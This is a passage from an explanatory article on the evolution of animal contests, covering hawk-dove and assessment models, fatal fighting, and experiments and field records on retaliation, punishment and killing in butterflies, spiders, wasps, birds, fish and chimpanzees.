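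*The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare*, a modelling study of bacteria that release toxins, found that making more toxin in response to a competitor's toxin was a particularly successful strategy. It concluded that reciprocation in bacteria makes attacks efficient and does not promote peaceful outcomes. Random attackers in the simulation die more often when the reply is stronger, but they do not hold back for fear of it.

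### Judging strength before a fight

Animals that can tell which of them is stronger may not need to fight. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that a harmless contest can reveal who would win a dangerous one. According to Leimar and McNamara, Geoff Parker extended this idea in 1974, arguing that harmless tactics evolve so that animals can judge each other's strength. He expected dangerous fights mainly between animals so similar that these tactics reveal no clear advantage.

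The sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced in 1983, models how animals might judge their relative strength during a contest. Each push or display gives both animals a rough reading of the difference in their strength. The average of these readings becomes more accurate as the contest goes on, and an animal gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker. Because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. Well-matched animals should therefore have the longest contests.

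A version of the model broadly matched contests between males of the cichlid fish *Nannacara anomala*. Displays that took little effort and revealed little came early, while behaviour that took more effort and revealed more came later, in long contests between similar males. Parker and Rubenstein found that selection favours short contests when the fitness lost by fighting is large compared with the value of the resource, when each round reveals a lot about fighting ability, and when the opponents differ greatly in ability.

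Animal weapons may change as rivals come to rely on assessment. According to a summary that Leimar and McNamara quote, weapons tend to start out small and very dangerous, like short, sharp horns. Later versions are larger and more complex, and rivals use them to judge each other.

Assessment prevents injuries, but it can leave the weaker animal with nothing. With V = 2 and C = 4 again, an attacker that would win three fights out of four does better to share if the weaker animal always fights back, and each gets 1. If the weaker animal can see that it would probably lose and retreats, the attacker gets 2 and the weaker animal gets 0. Nobody fights in either case and the total payoff is the same, but the weaker animal loses the protection of blind retaliation when it can recognise a stronger opponent.

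Animals with weapons would seem to gain most from assessing their rivals, since they risk the worst injuries. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* with data on 36 species. If animals compare themselves with their rivals, contests should last longer when the loser is strong and end sooner when the winner is strong. If each animal continues until it reaches its own limit, only the loser's strength should affect the contest's length.

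The result was the opposite of the prediction. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. On average, these animals seemed to fight to their own limit whoever the opponent was. Of the 14 species with less dangerous contests, five seemed to compare themselves with rivals, five seemed to fight to their own limit, and four fitted neither description.

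Armed animals may still take some account of their opponents' strength. Massote and colleagues mention species whose members assess each other before contact but stop once they start using weapons. Results also varied widely between samples, and researchers cannot time a contest if an animal avoids a stronger rival on sight. Still, the finding fits poorly with the idea that dangerous weapons lead to careful assessment. Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where losing a contest means losing most of one's chances to breed, so that leaving is hardly better than defeat.

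### The value of the future

In the hawk-dove game, every animal fights when V, the value of the contested resource, is greater than C, the loss from being injured. An animal that dies in a fight loses all the offspring it could have had by retreating, so in a fatal fight C is the value of the animal's future. Equally matched animals should therefore fight to the death when the resource is worth more than the offspring they could still expect if they retreated.

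Enquist and Leimar studied this in more detail in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990). They extended the sequential assessment game so that a contest can end when one animal gives up or dies. They found that the balance between the value of the resource and the value of the future is an important influence on how the animals fight. A weaker animal with no future has no reason to give up, even when it clearly sees that it is losing.

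Newly emerged honeybee queens are an extreme example. At most one can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death even though they are probably relatives. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, which are hard to find and therefore very valuable. Researchers have fitted a version of the model to these spiders, including its predictions of whether a contest ends in a lethal injury or with one male giving up.

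*Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* notes that fatal fighting, though rare among animals, is also more likely when a valuable resource is packed into a small space, especially if the competitors cannot leave. The *Steinernema* worms in that study live and breed inside a dead insect, where males coil around their rivals and often injure or kill them.

An animal that can breed without winning contests has more to lose by fighting. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* simulated animals forming a hierarchy and varied how much of their reproduction depended on rank. In the version where death was the only cost of fighting, animals of every rank fought less when less of their reproduction depended on rank. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that top-ranked animals became more cautious to avoid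 losing all their potential offspring, and those below them became more cautious still.

### Animals with nothing to lose

When animals defer to owners or to stronger rivals, those that always give way can lose any future chance of breeding, and with it their reason to avoid a fight. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It is why he doubted, as described earlier, that a convention could protect the owners of long-lasting territories.

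His argument extends to any visible difference, such as adult size, that would make the same animals lose for the rest of their lives. He called such a difference a divisive asymmetry. If small animals always gave way to larger ones and only winners bred, the smallest would never breed and would have no reason to follow the rule. A rule that the old give way to the young would fail for the same reason, because an old animal that gave way would have no later chance to breed.

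The hawk-dove payoffs show how much less cautious such an animal might become. If it gets nothing by retreating, it gains by fighting when pV > (1 − p)C, or when p > C/(V + C). The table compares this threshold with the one for an animal that could have shared the resource peacefully, with V = 2 throughout.

| What the animal loses if defeated (C) | Chance of winning needed if it could have had half | Chance of winning needed if it would get nothing |
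|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |

Being shut out of the resource makes a moderate difference to an animal that still has a good deal to lose, but an enormous difference to one with little to lose, which gains by attacking even an opponent that would beat it nineteen times out of twenty. Grafen therefore expected that even clearly stronger owners would have to fight for their territories, because displays of strength would not be enough. He expected the total harm from fighting to be roughly proportional to the number of animals without a territory.

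The same reasoning makes a weak animal's retaliation more credible. If a victim would lose its only chance to breed by retreating, it gains by fighting back at almost any odds. A stronger animal that takes everything may have to fight all its rivals, but leaving them a share of the resource gives them a reason to stay peaceful.

The poorest are not the most aggressive in every model. In *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* ("chicken" is another name for the hawk-dove game), a player's payoff depends on its current wealth. When half the population plays Hawk, players below a certain wealth do better as Doves, even if the resource is worth more than the cost of fighting. This seems to be because the model sets the same fighting cost for rich and poor, which gives the poor more reason to avoid it. In Grafen's argument, by contrast, an animal with worse prospects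 loses less when it is defeated. A poor animal that can still recover may therefore be cautious, while one that cannot recover is not.

Field evidence for the desperado effect is hard to interpret. The study *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* found that male speckled wood butterflies became bolder after losing a contest, although defeat usually makes animals less bold. It suggested something like the desperado effect as an explanation, since suitable territories are probably scarce. Yet Grafen had used this species as an example where his argument does not apply. The males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. These patches soon disappear and new ones form, so a male without a patch now may well have one in two hours.

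### When fighting ability evolves

The thresholds for p assume that fighting ability is fixed, but natural selection also acts on strength and weapons. In the model from *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (2024), each animal inherits a probability of playing Hawk and a fighting ability between 0 and 1, and both traits can evolve. When two Hawks meet, their abilities determine each one's chance of winning and how badly the loser is hurt.

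The model assumes that the cost of injury, C, always exceeds the value of the resource, V. Its analysis of how danger changes also assumes that behaviour evolves much faster than ability, so at each stage the share of Hawks settles at V/C, as in the ordinary hawk-dove game. If changes in ability raise C from 4 to 8 while V stays at 2, the share of Hawks falls from a half to a quarter, and contests between two Hawks fall from 25% to about 6% of the total. The average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so everyone is better off when fights are more dangerous. The researchers had wondered whether evolution would make fights as harmless as possible, and found a trade-off between how dangerous fights are and how often they happen.

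At the stable end point, all the animals have the same fighting ability. In the paper's example, an animal's chance of winning is its own ability divided by the sum of the two opponents' abilities. Beyond a certain point, greater ability works like recklessness and makes defeats more harmful. With V = 1 and C = 4, the stable ability is 0.625, and when two Hawks with that ability fight, each has an average payoff of −1.5. A Hawk with an ability of 0.75 would win about 55% of its fights against them, but each defeat would reduce its payoff by 4.75, so its average payoff would be about −1.61. A Hawk with an ability of 0.5 would also do worse, because it would win too rarely.

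The animals stay equal in this example because extra strength eventually does more harm than good. Without that drawback, stronger mutants would always do better, and strength would rise until all the animals reached its upper limit and were equal again. But the model makes equality easy to reach, since the analysis covers only end points where all the animals are alike and allows only one new type at a time.

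With V = 2 and C = 4, an attacker must win five fights in six for attacking a Retaliator to be worthwhile. Under the same rule for the chance of winning, that takes five times its victim's ability, and a mutant that is 10% stronger than the rest wins only about 52% of its fights. If ability grows in small steps, and each improvement spreads to the whole population before the next appears, retaliation can keep working through a long arms race. It would stop working if one animal made a very large gain at once, or kept adding small gains that its rivals could not match. Age, health and luck also create differences in strength that are not inherited, so even a genetically identical population would contain some animals that others could safely attack.

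## Controlled experiments on animals

When owners win most contests, an observer cannot easily tell whether they win because they own the territory, because they are stronger, or because the territory is worth more to them. Experimenters try to change one of these factors while keeping the others the same. They have swapped the owners of territories, made small spiders heavier, painted signs of strength on wasps, and played recordings of birds' songs on their neighbours' land.

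### Butterflies and patches of sunlight

The best-known test of Bourgeois, the strategy of fighting as owner and giving way as intruder, used male speckled wood butterflies. The males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When another male flies in, the owner takes off towards him, and the two circle each other until one leaves. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, a review of butterfly contests, describes such encounters as involving no apparent physical attack.

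In 1978 the biologist Nick Davies reported that when male speckled wood butterflies contested a patch of sunlight, the owner always won. When he removed owners, let other males settle in their patches, and then released the original owners, the replacements won. He also got two males to settle in the same patch so that both behaved as owners, and these contests lasted about ten times as long as usual.

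If strength had decided the contests, at least some of the original owners should have won their patches back. The long contests between two owners also fit the model, because a Bourgeois animal escalates whenever it believes it is the owner.

But owners also sit in the sun, and a butterfly needs warm muscles to fly well, so a male arriving from the shade may be at a disadvantage. Alison Stutt and Pat Willmer argued in 1998 that the warmer male wins. Davies's swap did not rule this out, because a replacement could bask while the original owner was away. Two males sharing a patch would both be warm, so their contest should also take longer to settle if warmth decides the winner.

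Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund tested the effect of residency again in 2004 and concluded that residency was not working as a convention. They thought that more aggressive males tend to become owners. This is hard to reconcile with Davies's swaps, since an aggressive owner should usually be able to take his patch back from an ordinary replacement.

Later work supports them on the importance of disposition. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* matched males that had never fought before and had no clear difference in ownership. The more active males won more often, while age and build had little influence and boldness was a poor predictor. This suggests that activity helps settle a contest when neither male is the owner, but the experiment didn't test whether ownership would override a difference in activity.

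When male butterflies compete for a sunlit patch, they are competing for something valuable. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, released virgin females into a large enclosure with one sunlit patch, one resident male and one non-resident. Residents got about twice as many matings, mainly because males usually discovered females as they flew through the sunlight.

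A more radical objection is that these flights may not be fights. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* proposes that a male chases another male for longer if that male looks more like a possible mate. In one experiment, speckled woods marked with a red dot won more contests than those marked with a green dot. On this view, the red dot made a male less attractive, so his opponent soon gave up the chase and the red male "won". If that is right, neither male is threatening the other, and the hawk-dove game is the wrong model for the species.

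The speckled wood butterfly is therefore no longer good evidence for a pure ownership convention. Davies showed that changing which male owned a territory could change which male won, but owners also differ from intruders in temperature and perhaps in temperament. Biologists still disagree about what the males are doing when they meet.

### Signs of strength in spiders and wasps

Susan Riechert altered an apparent sign of strength in funnel-web spiders (*Agelenopsis aperta*), which compete for places to build their webs. The heavier spider usually wins, often without a bite, and the spiders can sense each other's weight through vibrations in the web. Gluing a small weight to the lighter spider could change it from loser to winner.

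The extra weight gave the spider no more muscle or venom and may have hindered it. Its opponent probably left because it judged the spider to be heavier. This supports the idea behind the sequential assessment game, that animals use the harmless stages of a contest to find out who would win a dangerous fight. It also shows that a false signal can work if the opponent retreats before testing it.

False signals work less well in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. Females have black markings on their faces. According to *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, females with more broken patterns are better fighters, and rivals avoid them. The markings partly reflect how a wasp developed. Across six populations, larger wasps tended to have more broken patterns, and wasps with parasites had less broken ones.

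Attacks by rivals may keep wasps' facial markings honest as signals of strength, even though a weak wasp would seem to gain a great deal by looking strong. In 2004, Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale painted some wasps' faces to make them look stronger than they were. Rivals attacked these wasps more than wasps whose faces were painted without changing the signal. In 2010, Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo also gave some wasps a hormone that made them more aggressive. Wasps that looked strong but behaved weakly received more aggression, while wasps that both looked and behaved strong did not, so the mismatch seems to have provoked the attacks.

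Biologists often call this social punishment, but it meets only part of Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition, which requires the offender to behave better towards the punisher afterwards. A wasp cannot change its facial markings to correct the false signal. The rival may simply have found that its opponent was weaker than it looked and used the advantage to gain a higher rank at once. The bluffer suffers more attacks in either case, but the rival needs no future benefit to make attacking worthwhile.

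Wasps that live together meet repeatedly at close quarters, so they have many chances to discover a bluff. A spider that leaves a web because its rival seems heavy never finds out that the extra weight was glued on. This may explain why the same kind of deception worked for spiders and backfired for wasps, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Neighbours that trespass

Many territorial animals attack strangers more readily than they attack neighbours, which biologists call the dear enemy effect. Neighbours save time and energy by leaving each other alone, but an animal that always tolerated its neighbour could lose land to it. In a repeated game, tolerance can last if each animal makes it conditional on the other's behaviour, as in tit for tat. Experimenters have tested this by making a neighbour appear to have broken the truce.

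Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, played songs to male warblers through loudspeakers in a North Carolina forest. Each test began with a neighbour's song played near its shared boundary with the listener. Godard then played the same neighbour's song twice from at least 50 metres inside the listener's territory, which was typically 100 to 150 metres across. At least 45 minutes later, Godard played the song from the boundary again. For comparison, each male was also tested on another day with a different neighbour's song at the boundary and a stranger's song inside the territory.

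The analysis covered ten of the twelve males tested. After a neighbour had seemed to intrude, all seven measures of aggression towards its song at the boundary increased. For example, the males approached sooner, came closer and stayed longer. After a stranger's intrusion, only three measures rose, and by much less. So the warblers responded more strongly to the particular bird that had trespassed, and were not just agitated by an intrusion.

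Godard left open two explanations for this. A warbler might retaliate under a rule like tit for tat, or it might have learned that its neighbour now wanted more land and adjusted its effort to match. In the second case, the warbler needs only an up-to-date estimate of how hard its neighbour will press, not a policy of answering offences. Both explanations predict the same rise in aggression, and both could be true.

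*Good neighbour, bad neighbour* (Akçay, Wood and colleagues, 2009) made a stricter comparison in song sparrows, using males that live beside the same neighbours all year. After a simulated intrusion by one neighbour, the males responded more strongly to that neighbour's song than to the song of another neighbour that had not intruded. Earlier research had found conditional retaliation in migratory species but not in species with long-term neighbours, which left open the possibility that such neighbours may be more forgiving.

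The next experiment tested whether a sparrow would also respond to an offence against another sparrow. Akçay, Reed and colleagues (2010), in *Indirect reciprocity*, fitted ten males in a Seattle park with radio transmitters so they could follow each bird while it listened. They played one neighbour's song from inside another neighbour's territory. Thirty minutes later, they played the song of either the apparent intruder or its victim from that bird's side of its boundary with the listener, and the other song 15 minutes after that. Half the listeners heard the victim first.

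| Listener's response at the boundary | to the intruder's song | to the victim's song |
|---|---|---|
| Males that approached | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average time before approaching | 44 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Average closest distance | 19.5 metres | 30 metres |
| Average number of flights | 2.9 | 0.8 |

(A male that never approached counted as taking 120 seconds.)

The gap between the average responses was about 1.2 times the usual variation between birds, compared with about 1.3 times in the earlier experiment, where the neighbour had intruded on the listener's own territory. With only ten males the estimate is rough, but the sparrows seem to have taken an offence against a neighbour nearly as seriously as one against themselves.

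The loudspeaker played song steadily during the intrusion, while real sparrows sing little when they approach an intruder, so the listeners might have been reacting to whichever neighbour had sung more. Akçay and colleagues argued that this was unlikely because sparrows often sing at length on their own land without provoking their neighbours. They also found that listeners later responded less strongly to victims that had responded more vigorously to the intrusion. If any activity made a bird seem threatening, listeners should have responded more strongly to those victims.

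Unlike the animals in the eavesdropping models, these sparrows treated attackers and defenders differently. They may have recognised the victim as the injured party, or they may have been wary of provoking a vigorous defender, as models of reputation suggest. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The sparrows could tell which bird was at fault because it was singing on the other's land. When two neighbours fight at their shared boundary, an onlooker has no such clue. One of them may be retaliating for an earlier intrusion, and if onlookers attacked the retaliator, the truce could break down among all the neighbours. Akçay and colleagues suggest that simple rules may be enough where each animal deals repeatedly with only a few neighbours (their sparrows had three to five).

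Olendorf, Getty and colleagues (2004) found in *Male red-winged blackbirds distrust unreliable and sexually attractive neighbours* that red-winged blackbirds also become more aggressive towards neighbours that have recently become more aggressive towards them. Males of this species often help their neighbours drive predators away from nests, so they can also respond by withholding help. In experiments reported in *Cooperative nest defence in red-winged blackbirds*, Olendorf, Getty and Scribner (2004) found that males gave less help after a neighbour appeared to have failed to help them. Withholding help avoids the danger of an attack, so a bird can do this even to a stronger neighbour.

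Results from Carolina wrens are less clear. Hyman (2002) asked in *Conditional strategies in territorial defense* whether these birds, which also keep their territories all year, play tit for tat. Later researchers sometimes list the wrens among species that retaliate, but Akçay, Wood and colleagues wrote in 2009 that nobody had yet found such a strategy in species with long-term neighbours.

### Retaliation or defence?

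Tit for tat also requires an animal to forgive as soon as its opponent behaves well again. Sogawa and Kohda (2018), in *Tit for Tat in the Dear Enemy Relationship Between Territorial Females*, point out that male songbirds do not seem to do this, since they stay aggressive towards a trespasser even after it has returned to its own territory. Godard did not test forgiveness, but noticed no increase in conflict between the warblers on later days.

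Sogawa and Kohda looked for forgiveness in female *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a small cichlid fish. They put two females in tanks side by side and gave them four days to become tolerant neighbours. Then they moved one into a clear box in the middle of the other's tank for five minutes, and moved her back. They did this with eight resident females, each of which had also faced a stranger in the box.

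The residents attacked the neighbour in the box as much as they attacked the stranger, but almost completely stopped once she was back in her own tank. In a separate test with six other females, the researchers moved the stranger into the neighbour's tank after it had intruded, and the residents kept attacking it. Sogawa and Kohda concluded that these fish follow tit for tat.

Most of this behaviour could be explained by a simpler rule that requires no memory of offences. A fish could attack any fish inside its territory, as a Bourgeois owner does, and tolerate familiar fish outside it. There is better evidence of memory in where residents spent their time. They stayed near the boundary for longer after a neighbour had intruded, but not after a stranger had, so they seem to have been watching the neighbour even though they no longer attacked it.

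In the repeated hawk-dove game, a single reprisal never deterred an attack, but longer retaliation could. By the same logic, the songbirds' unforgiving behaviour should discourage trespass more than the fish's forgiving behaviour, unless the attacks during an intrusion already cancel out the intruder's gain.

Male songbirds may also stay aggressive to stop neighbours from entering their territories and mating with their partners. Akçay, Wood and colleagues suggested that this might be the main function of the increased aggression. Mennill, in *Enemies are not always dear*, played recordings to wild male song sparrows and found that their tolerance of neighbours depended on whether their own mates were fertile. The blackbirds' distrust of sexually attractive neighbours is also consistent with this explanation.

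If males are guarding their mates, an owner benefits at once from chasing an intruder, so the chase is worthwhile even if it has no effect on how the intruder behaves next time. The intruder still meets more resistance and may be deterred, but the theory of punishment is not needed to explain why the owner risks a fight.

### Punishment and threats in fish

Cleaner fish provide a clearer test of punishment. The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger fish (clients), but it prefers to bite the client's own tissue. A bitten client often leaves. When a male and a female clean the same client, the first to bite gets the better food, but both lose the client. Males are larger and may chase a female that has cheated by biting.

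Nichola Raihani and her colleagues reproduced this situation in 2010 with a plastic plate in place of the client. The plate held fish flakes and pieces of prawn, which the cleaners prefer to flakes. When either the male or the female ate prawn, the researchers took the plate away. Males chased females that had eaten prawn, and the females were then less likely to do so again. The plate stayed longer when the female kept to flakes, so the male had more time to eat.

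The experiment covers more of Clutton-Brock and Parker's definition than the experiments on birds or wasps do. The male accepts a small immediate loss, the female changes her behaviour, and he benefits from the change. The experiment also fits the expectation that punishment will come mostly from the stronger animal, because a large male risks little by chasing a smaller female. However, it measured the benefit in food over a series of feeding trials, not in offspring.

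Punishment deters best when the offender expects to be caught. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, a female fed from a plate with 12 flakes and 2 pieces of prawn while her male partner was behind either a clear or an opaque screen. After she ate prawn, the researchers let the male out and watched for about 30 seconds to see whether he chased her. They expected females to cheat more when the male was behind the opaque screen if females track what their partners can see, and they concluded that females do.

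A long future together evidently doesn't guarantee the best behaviour. A male that expects to feed with the same female again has more to gain by improving her behaviour, which could make punishment most effective in familiar pairs. But he may also harm himself by harming a mate on whose breeding he depends. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* describes experiments that compared these possibilities, using 12 established pairs in each of two years. Females cooperated more with the males they did not know.

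Clients can also influence cleaners by leaving. Cant describes experiments in which some plates moved away when a cleaner ate the preferred food and others stayed. The cleaners quickly learned to cooperate more with the plates that moved away. Because the researchers controlled the plates, the experiments show that cleaners respond to a partner leaving, but not that real clients leave. The evidence for that comes from observations on the reef.

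Coral gobies may be an example of a threat that works without being carried out. In *Paragobiodon xanthosomus*, the largest fish in a group breed and the others wait their turn in order of size. Each fish stays somewhat smaller than the one above it, and observers rarely see an eviction. The smaller fish might stay small to avoid eviction, or because they get less to eat.

In 2007, Marian Wong and her colleagues paired fish of different sizes in a laboratory. The bigger fish tolerated the smaller one when the size difference was large, but drove it out when the difference was less than the smallest found in natural groups. The largest subordinates often drove out the bigger fish they were paired with, so the bigger fish had good reason to evict them, which makes the threat of eviction a warning in Schelling's terms.

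*Stress, Subordination, and Anomalies of Feeding Across the Tree of Life* describes a second experiment, published in 2008, in which Wong and her colleagues gave extra food to the fish ranked fourth in their groups. These fish began to grow faster than the ones ranked just above them. About half soon stopped eating the extra food, although no larger fish was interfering. As Cant describes the results, subordinates stop feeding as they approach the size at which eviction becomes likely.

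Together the experiments are strong evidence that the threat of eviction limits growth. The first shows that breaking the size rule leads to eviction, and the second shows that the fish keep to the rule even when food is plentiful. The experiments don't show that a goby foresees being evicted. A fish that inherited a tendency to lose its appetite when it was nearly as large as its superior would behave the same way, and selection could favour that tendency because fish without it were evicted.

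Cant gives two reasons why the threat is unusually effective. Researchers have not seen adult fish in such size-based groups move between established groups, so eviction is probably disastrous. A fish also cannot shrink back once it has grown too large, so it has to stop growing before then.

Experiments on whether animals enforce help give less consistent results. Under the "pay-to-stay" hypothesis, a subordinate must help the breeders or lose its place in the group. In one experiment, on the cichlid species that Sogawa and Kohda studied, researchers removed helpers for four to six hours. When the helpers returned, the breeders attacked or evicted some of them, and those that stayed worked harder. In another experiment, researchers kept helpers from joining in defence against a predator. The helpers made up for it with extra work afterwards, but the breeders did not evict them. The extra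 work may have appeased the breeders, or the lapse may have been too short to provoke eviction.

*Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection* took the same approach with 30 groups of wild anemonefish in Papua New Guinea. Divers prevented subordinates from helping and watched for increased aggression from the dominant fish and appeasement from the subordinates. The study concluded that paying to stay drives the evolution of helping in anemonefish, which supports the hypothesis in a second kind of fish. Cant found very little evidence for it in most other species, partly because few people had done the experiment.

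Experiments on animals that breed in groups have given little support to the idea that dominants share breeding to keep subordinates from leaving. If they did, they should share more when subordinates have better alternatives. Researchers changed those alternatives for a social bee and a cichlid and found no effect on how the animals shared reproduction. Other researchers reduced the number of young that subordinate males fathered, and the males never left. Subordinates may do better to stay even without breeding, because they can expect to inherit a breeding place later.

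### Effects on the attacker's success

In the models, retaliation works by reducing the number of offspring an attacker has. The bird experiments cannot measure this, because the intruder is a loudspeaker. Sogawa and Kohda's experiment cannot measure it either, because the cichlid they moved into another's tank was safe inside a box. In both cases the researchers measured how strongly an owner responds, but did not measure how much a real intruder would lose.

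Even the benefit of breaking a truce is uncertain. Godard noted that a male hooded warbler might gain a second mate by enlarging his territory, which would make trespass tempting and create a prisoner's dilemma. But two neighbours may have set their boundary where extra land was no longer worth defending. Neither would then gain by moving it, and both would respect it without any threat of retaliation. Godard did not measure the costs and benefits needed to tell which is the case.

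One study tested whether tolerance of neighbours affects reproduction. In *No reproductive fitness benefits of dear enemy behaviour in a territorial songbird*, Reichert, Crane and colleagues (2021) repeatedly played songs to male great tits to imitate a new neighbour settling next to them. On average, the males approached and sang less as the playbacks went on, but only some then responded more strongly to a stranger. The researchers also monitored the birds' nests and tested the paternity of the young. Males that had become tolerant neither lost paternity nor had greater reproductive success.

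Reichert and colleagues still think that the general ability to tell neighbours from strangers is probably useful. A male's tolerance of a simulated neighbour is only loosely connected with how many young he raises, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. Their study also measured the success of the tolerant male, but deterrence depends on the success of a male that breaks the truce.

The gobies come closest to meeting that requirement, because a fish that loses its place in the group probably also loses its chance to breed. None of these experiments measured the effect directly, which would require following real offenders for the rest of their lives and comparing those whose victims retaliated with those whose victims did not. The experiments give good evidence that many animals treat an offender differently from an innocent neighbour, but much weaker evidence that the offender would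 have had more offspring if it had not offended.

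## Field records of killing and of one-sided punishment

Biologists can't stage killings between wild chimpanzees, so to learn where restraint fails they collect cases from the wild and compare them with the models. The models predict killing when the attacker risks very little, or when an animal that backs down would have almost no chance of breeding. Records of chimpanzees bear mainly on the first condition, and records of insects on the second.

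### Killings among chimpanzees

Chimpanzee communities defend a shared territory, but their members travel in smaller parties that keep changing, so a large party of males may come across a lone neighbour. In 1991 Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham argued that this explains why chimpanzees kill. Under their imbalance-of-power hypothesis, males attack neighbours when they outnumber them heavily enough to run little risk of injury, and they benefit later because the rival community is weaker.

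*Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, studied for a total of 426 years. It counted 152 killings by members of 15 communities. Researchers saw 58 of these, inferred 41 from strong evidence such as a body with many bite wounds, and only suspected the other 53, for example because a healthy animal had disappeared. The main analysis left out the suspected cases. In four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative, there was one suspected killing and no confirmed one.

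In 62 of the 99 stronger cases, the victim belonged to a different community from its attackers. Meetings between communities are rare, and at Kanyawara in Uganda they occurred on only 1.9% of the days when researchers followed the chimpanzees. If other sites are similar, a killing was more than eighty times as likely on a day with such a meeting as on a day without one.

Wilson and his colleagues knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side in 30 of the killings between communities. The median was eight attackers per defender, with a range of 1 to 32. A typical attacking party had nine males, while a typical losing party had one female and no males.

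Retaliation cannot deter attackers who outnumber their victim eight to one. With V = 2 and C = 4, attacking a Retaliator is worthwhile for an animal that wins more than five fights in six, and eight chimpanzees will nearly always beat one. Even if the victim always seriously injured one attacker, each attacker would lose only 0.5 on average.

Repeated encounters don't solve the problem either. Neighbouring communities may share a border for decades, and in the repeated hawk-dove game this would give both a reason to hold back. But a dead victim cannot fight at the next meeting, and its community has fewer members left to retaliate. In 2010 John Mitani and his colleagues reported that a community expanded its territory after killing a number of its neighbours.

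Low risk is only part of the explanation. The most frequent victims were unweaned infants, and attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and left her alive, although they seemed capable of killing her too. So the attackers must have had something to gain from the infant's death in particular. One possible gain is that the mother is ready to mate again sooner.

The median ratio of 8 to 1 also does not show that equal numbers protect chimpanzees, because all 30 pooled cases are killings. If most meetings between communities were just as unequal, the median would be about 8 to 1 even if numbers made no difference to the outcome. Researchers would need to compare it with the ratios at meetings where nobody died. Even that comparison would leave out occasions when males heard a large party of neighbours and stayed away.

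### Whether people caused the killings

Some anthropologists blame human activity for killings among chimpanzees. Researchers at some sites used to give chimpanzees food, and elsewhere people have cut down forest, hunted the animals or brought in diseases. On this view, these disturbances made aggression worse, and killing is an accidental result that brings the killers no benefit. Killings should then be most common at the most disturbed sites and should have become more common over the years.

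Wilson and colleagues tested this by recording whether people had regularly fed each community, how large its protected area was, and how disturbed its site was. To measure disturbance, the directors of each site rated five kinds, including hunting and habitat damage, from 1 to 4. The researchers then compared 16 statistical models of the number of killings. Some models used these three measures, while others used the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the community belonged to the eastern or western population.

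The best model used only the number of males and population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model with all three measures of human impact. In the averaged estimates, ten extra adult males were associated with about twice as many killings. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most. The rate had not risen over time after the researchers adjusted for the growing number of communities under study.

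This is strong evidence against human disturbance as the main cause, but the reason for the differences between communities is less clear. Only population density had a clear effect when Wilson and colleagues left out Ngogo, which had unusually many males, and only the number of males did when they added the suspected killings.

Later records fit the pattern poorly. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* describes a community in Gabon that had only seven or eight adult males but killed 0.8 neighbours a year, more than any other community in a long-term study except Ngogo, at 1.38. At Taï in Ivory Coast, killings were rare even in the past, when communities were larger and density was higher. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that where food is plentiful and predictable, males and females can travel in larger parties, so neighbours meet on more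 equal terms. That would support the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which depends on how many animals are present at a meeting rather than in the community. But food supply varies with party size and might also affect killing in other ways.

Killings are also rare enough for chance to matter. The 99 cases average about one per community every four years, so a few attacks can make a community look exceptionally violent, and a decade without killings does not show that it is peaceful. After decades of chimpanzee research, *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* presented a lethal encounter observed in the Issa Valley, Tanzania, as the first between communities in a savannah population.

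### Insects that fight to the death

The most dangerous fights between animals of the same species occur among invertebrates. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports that males of some fig wasps and of the parasitic wasp *Melittobia* cut off rivals' limbs and heads with their jaws. The theory of fatal fighting predicts such fights when an animal's future is worth little compared with what it is fighting for.

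A short life cannot by itself explain why some male fig wasps kill each other. Cook, Reuter and colleagues explain in *Fighting in fig wasps* that the wingless, armoured males of many species regularly fight to the death over females inside a fig. The females mate and fly away, while the males die in the fig where they hatched. But wingless males of other species also die in their figs, and they hardly fight at all.

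W. D. Hamilton thought kinship might explain the difference, with males fighting less in species where their rivals are usually brothers. As *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* recounts, West and colleagues later found no such effect. They compared 25 fig wasp species by scoring the males' injuries, from half a point for a lost antenna to 8 points for a lost head. In the most violent species, nearly half the males were severely injured. Injuries were worse in species with fewer females per fig, and the number of females accounted for about 28% of the variation between species.

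The average number of females per fig ranged from fewer than 2 to more than 570. A male in a fig with only two females loses half his possible mates if he gives one up, while a male in a fig with hundreds can retreat and find another. The fig wasps therefore support the theory if "future" means the chances to breed that an animal keeps by retreating, rather than the time it has left to live.

Kinship may have so little effect because all the males in a fig compete for the same females. A male that spares his brother gains little if the brother then takes mates from their other brothers. Cook and colleagues also suggest that brothers may seldom share a fig, or that males may not recognise their brothers.

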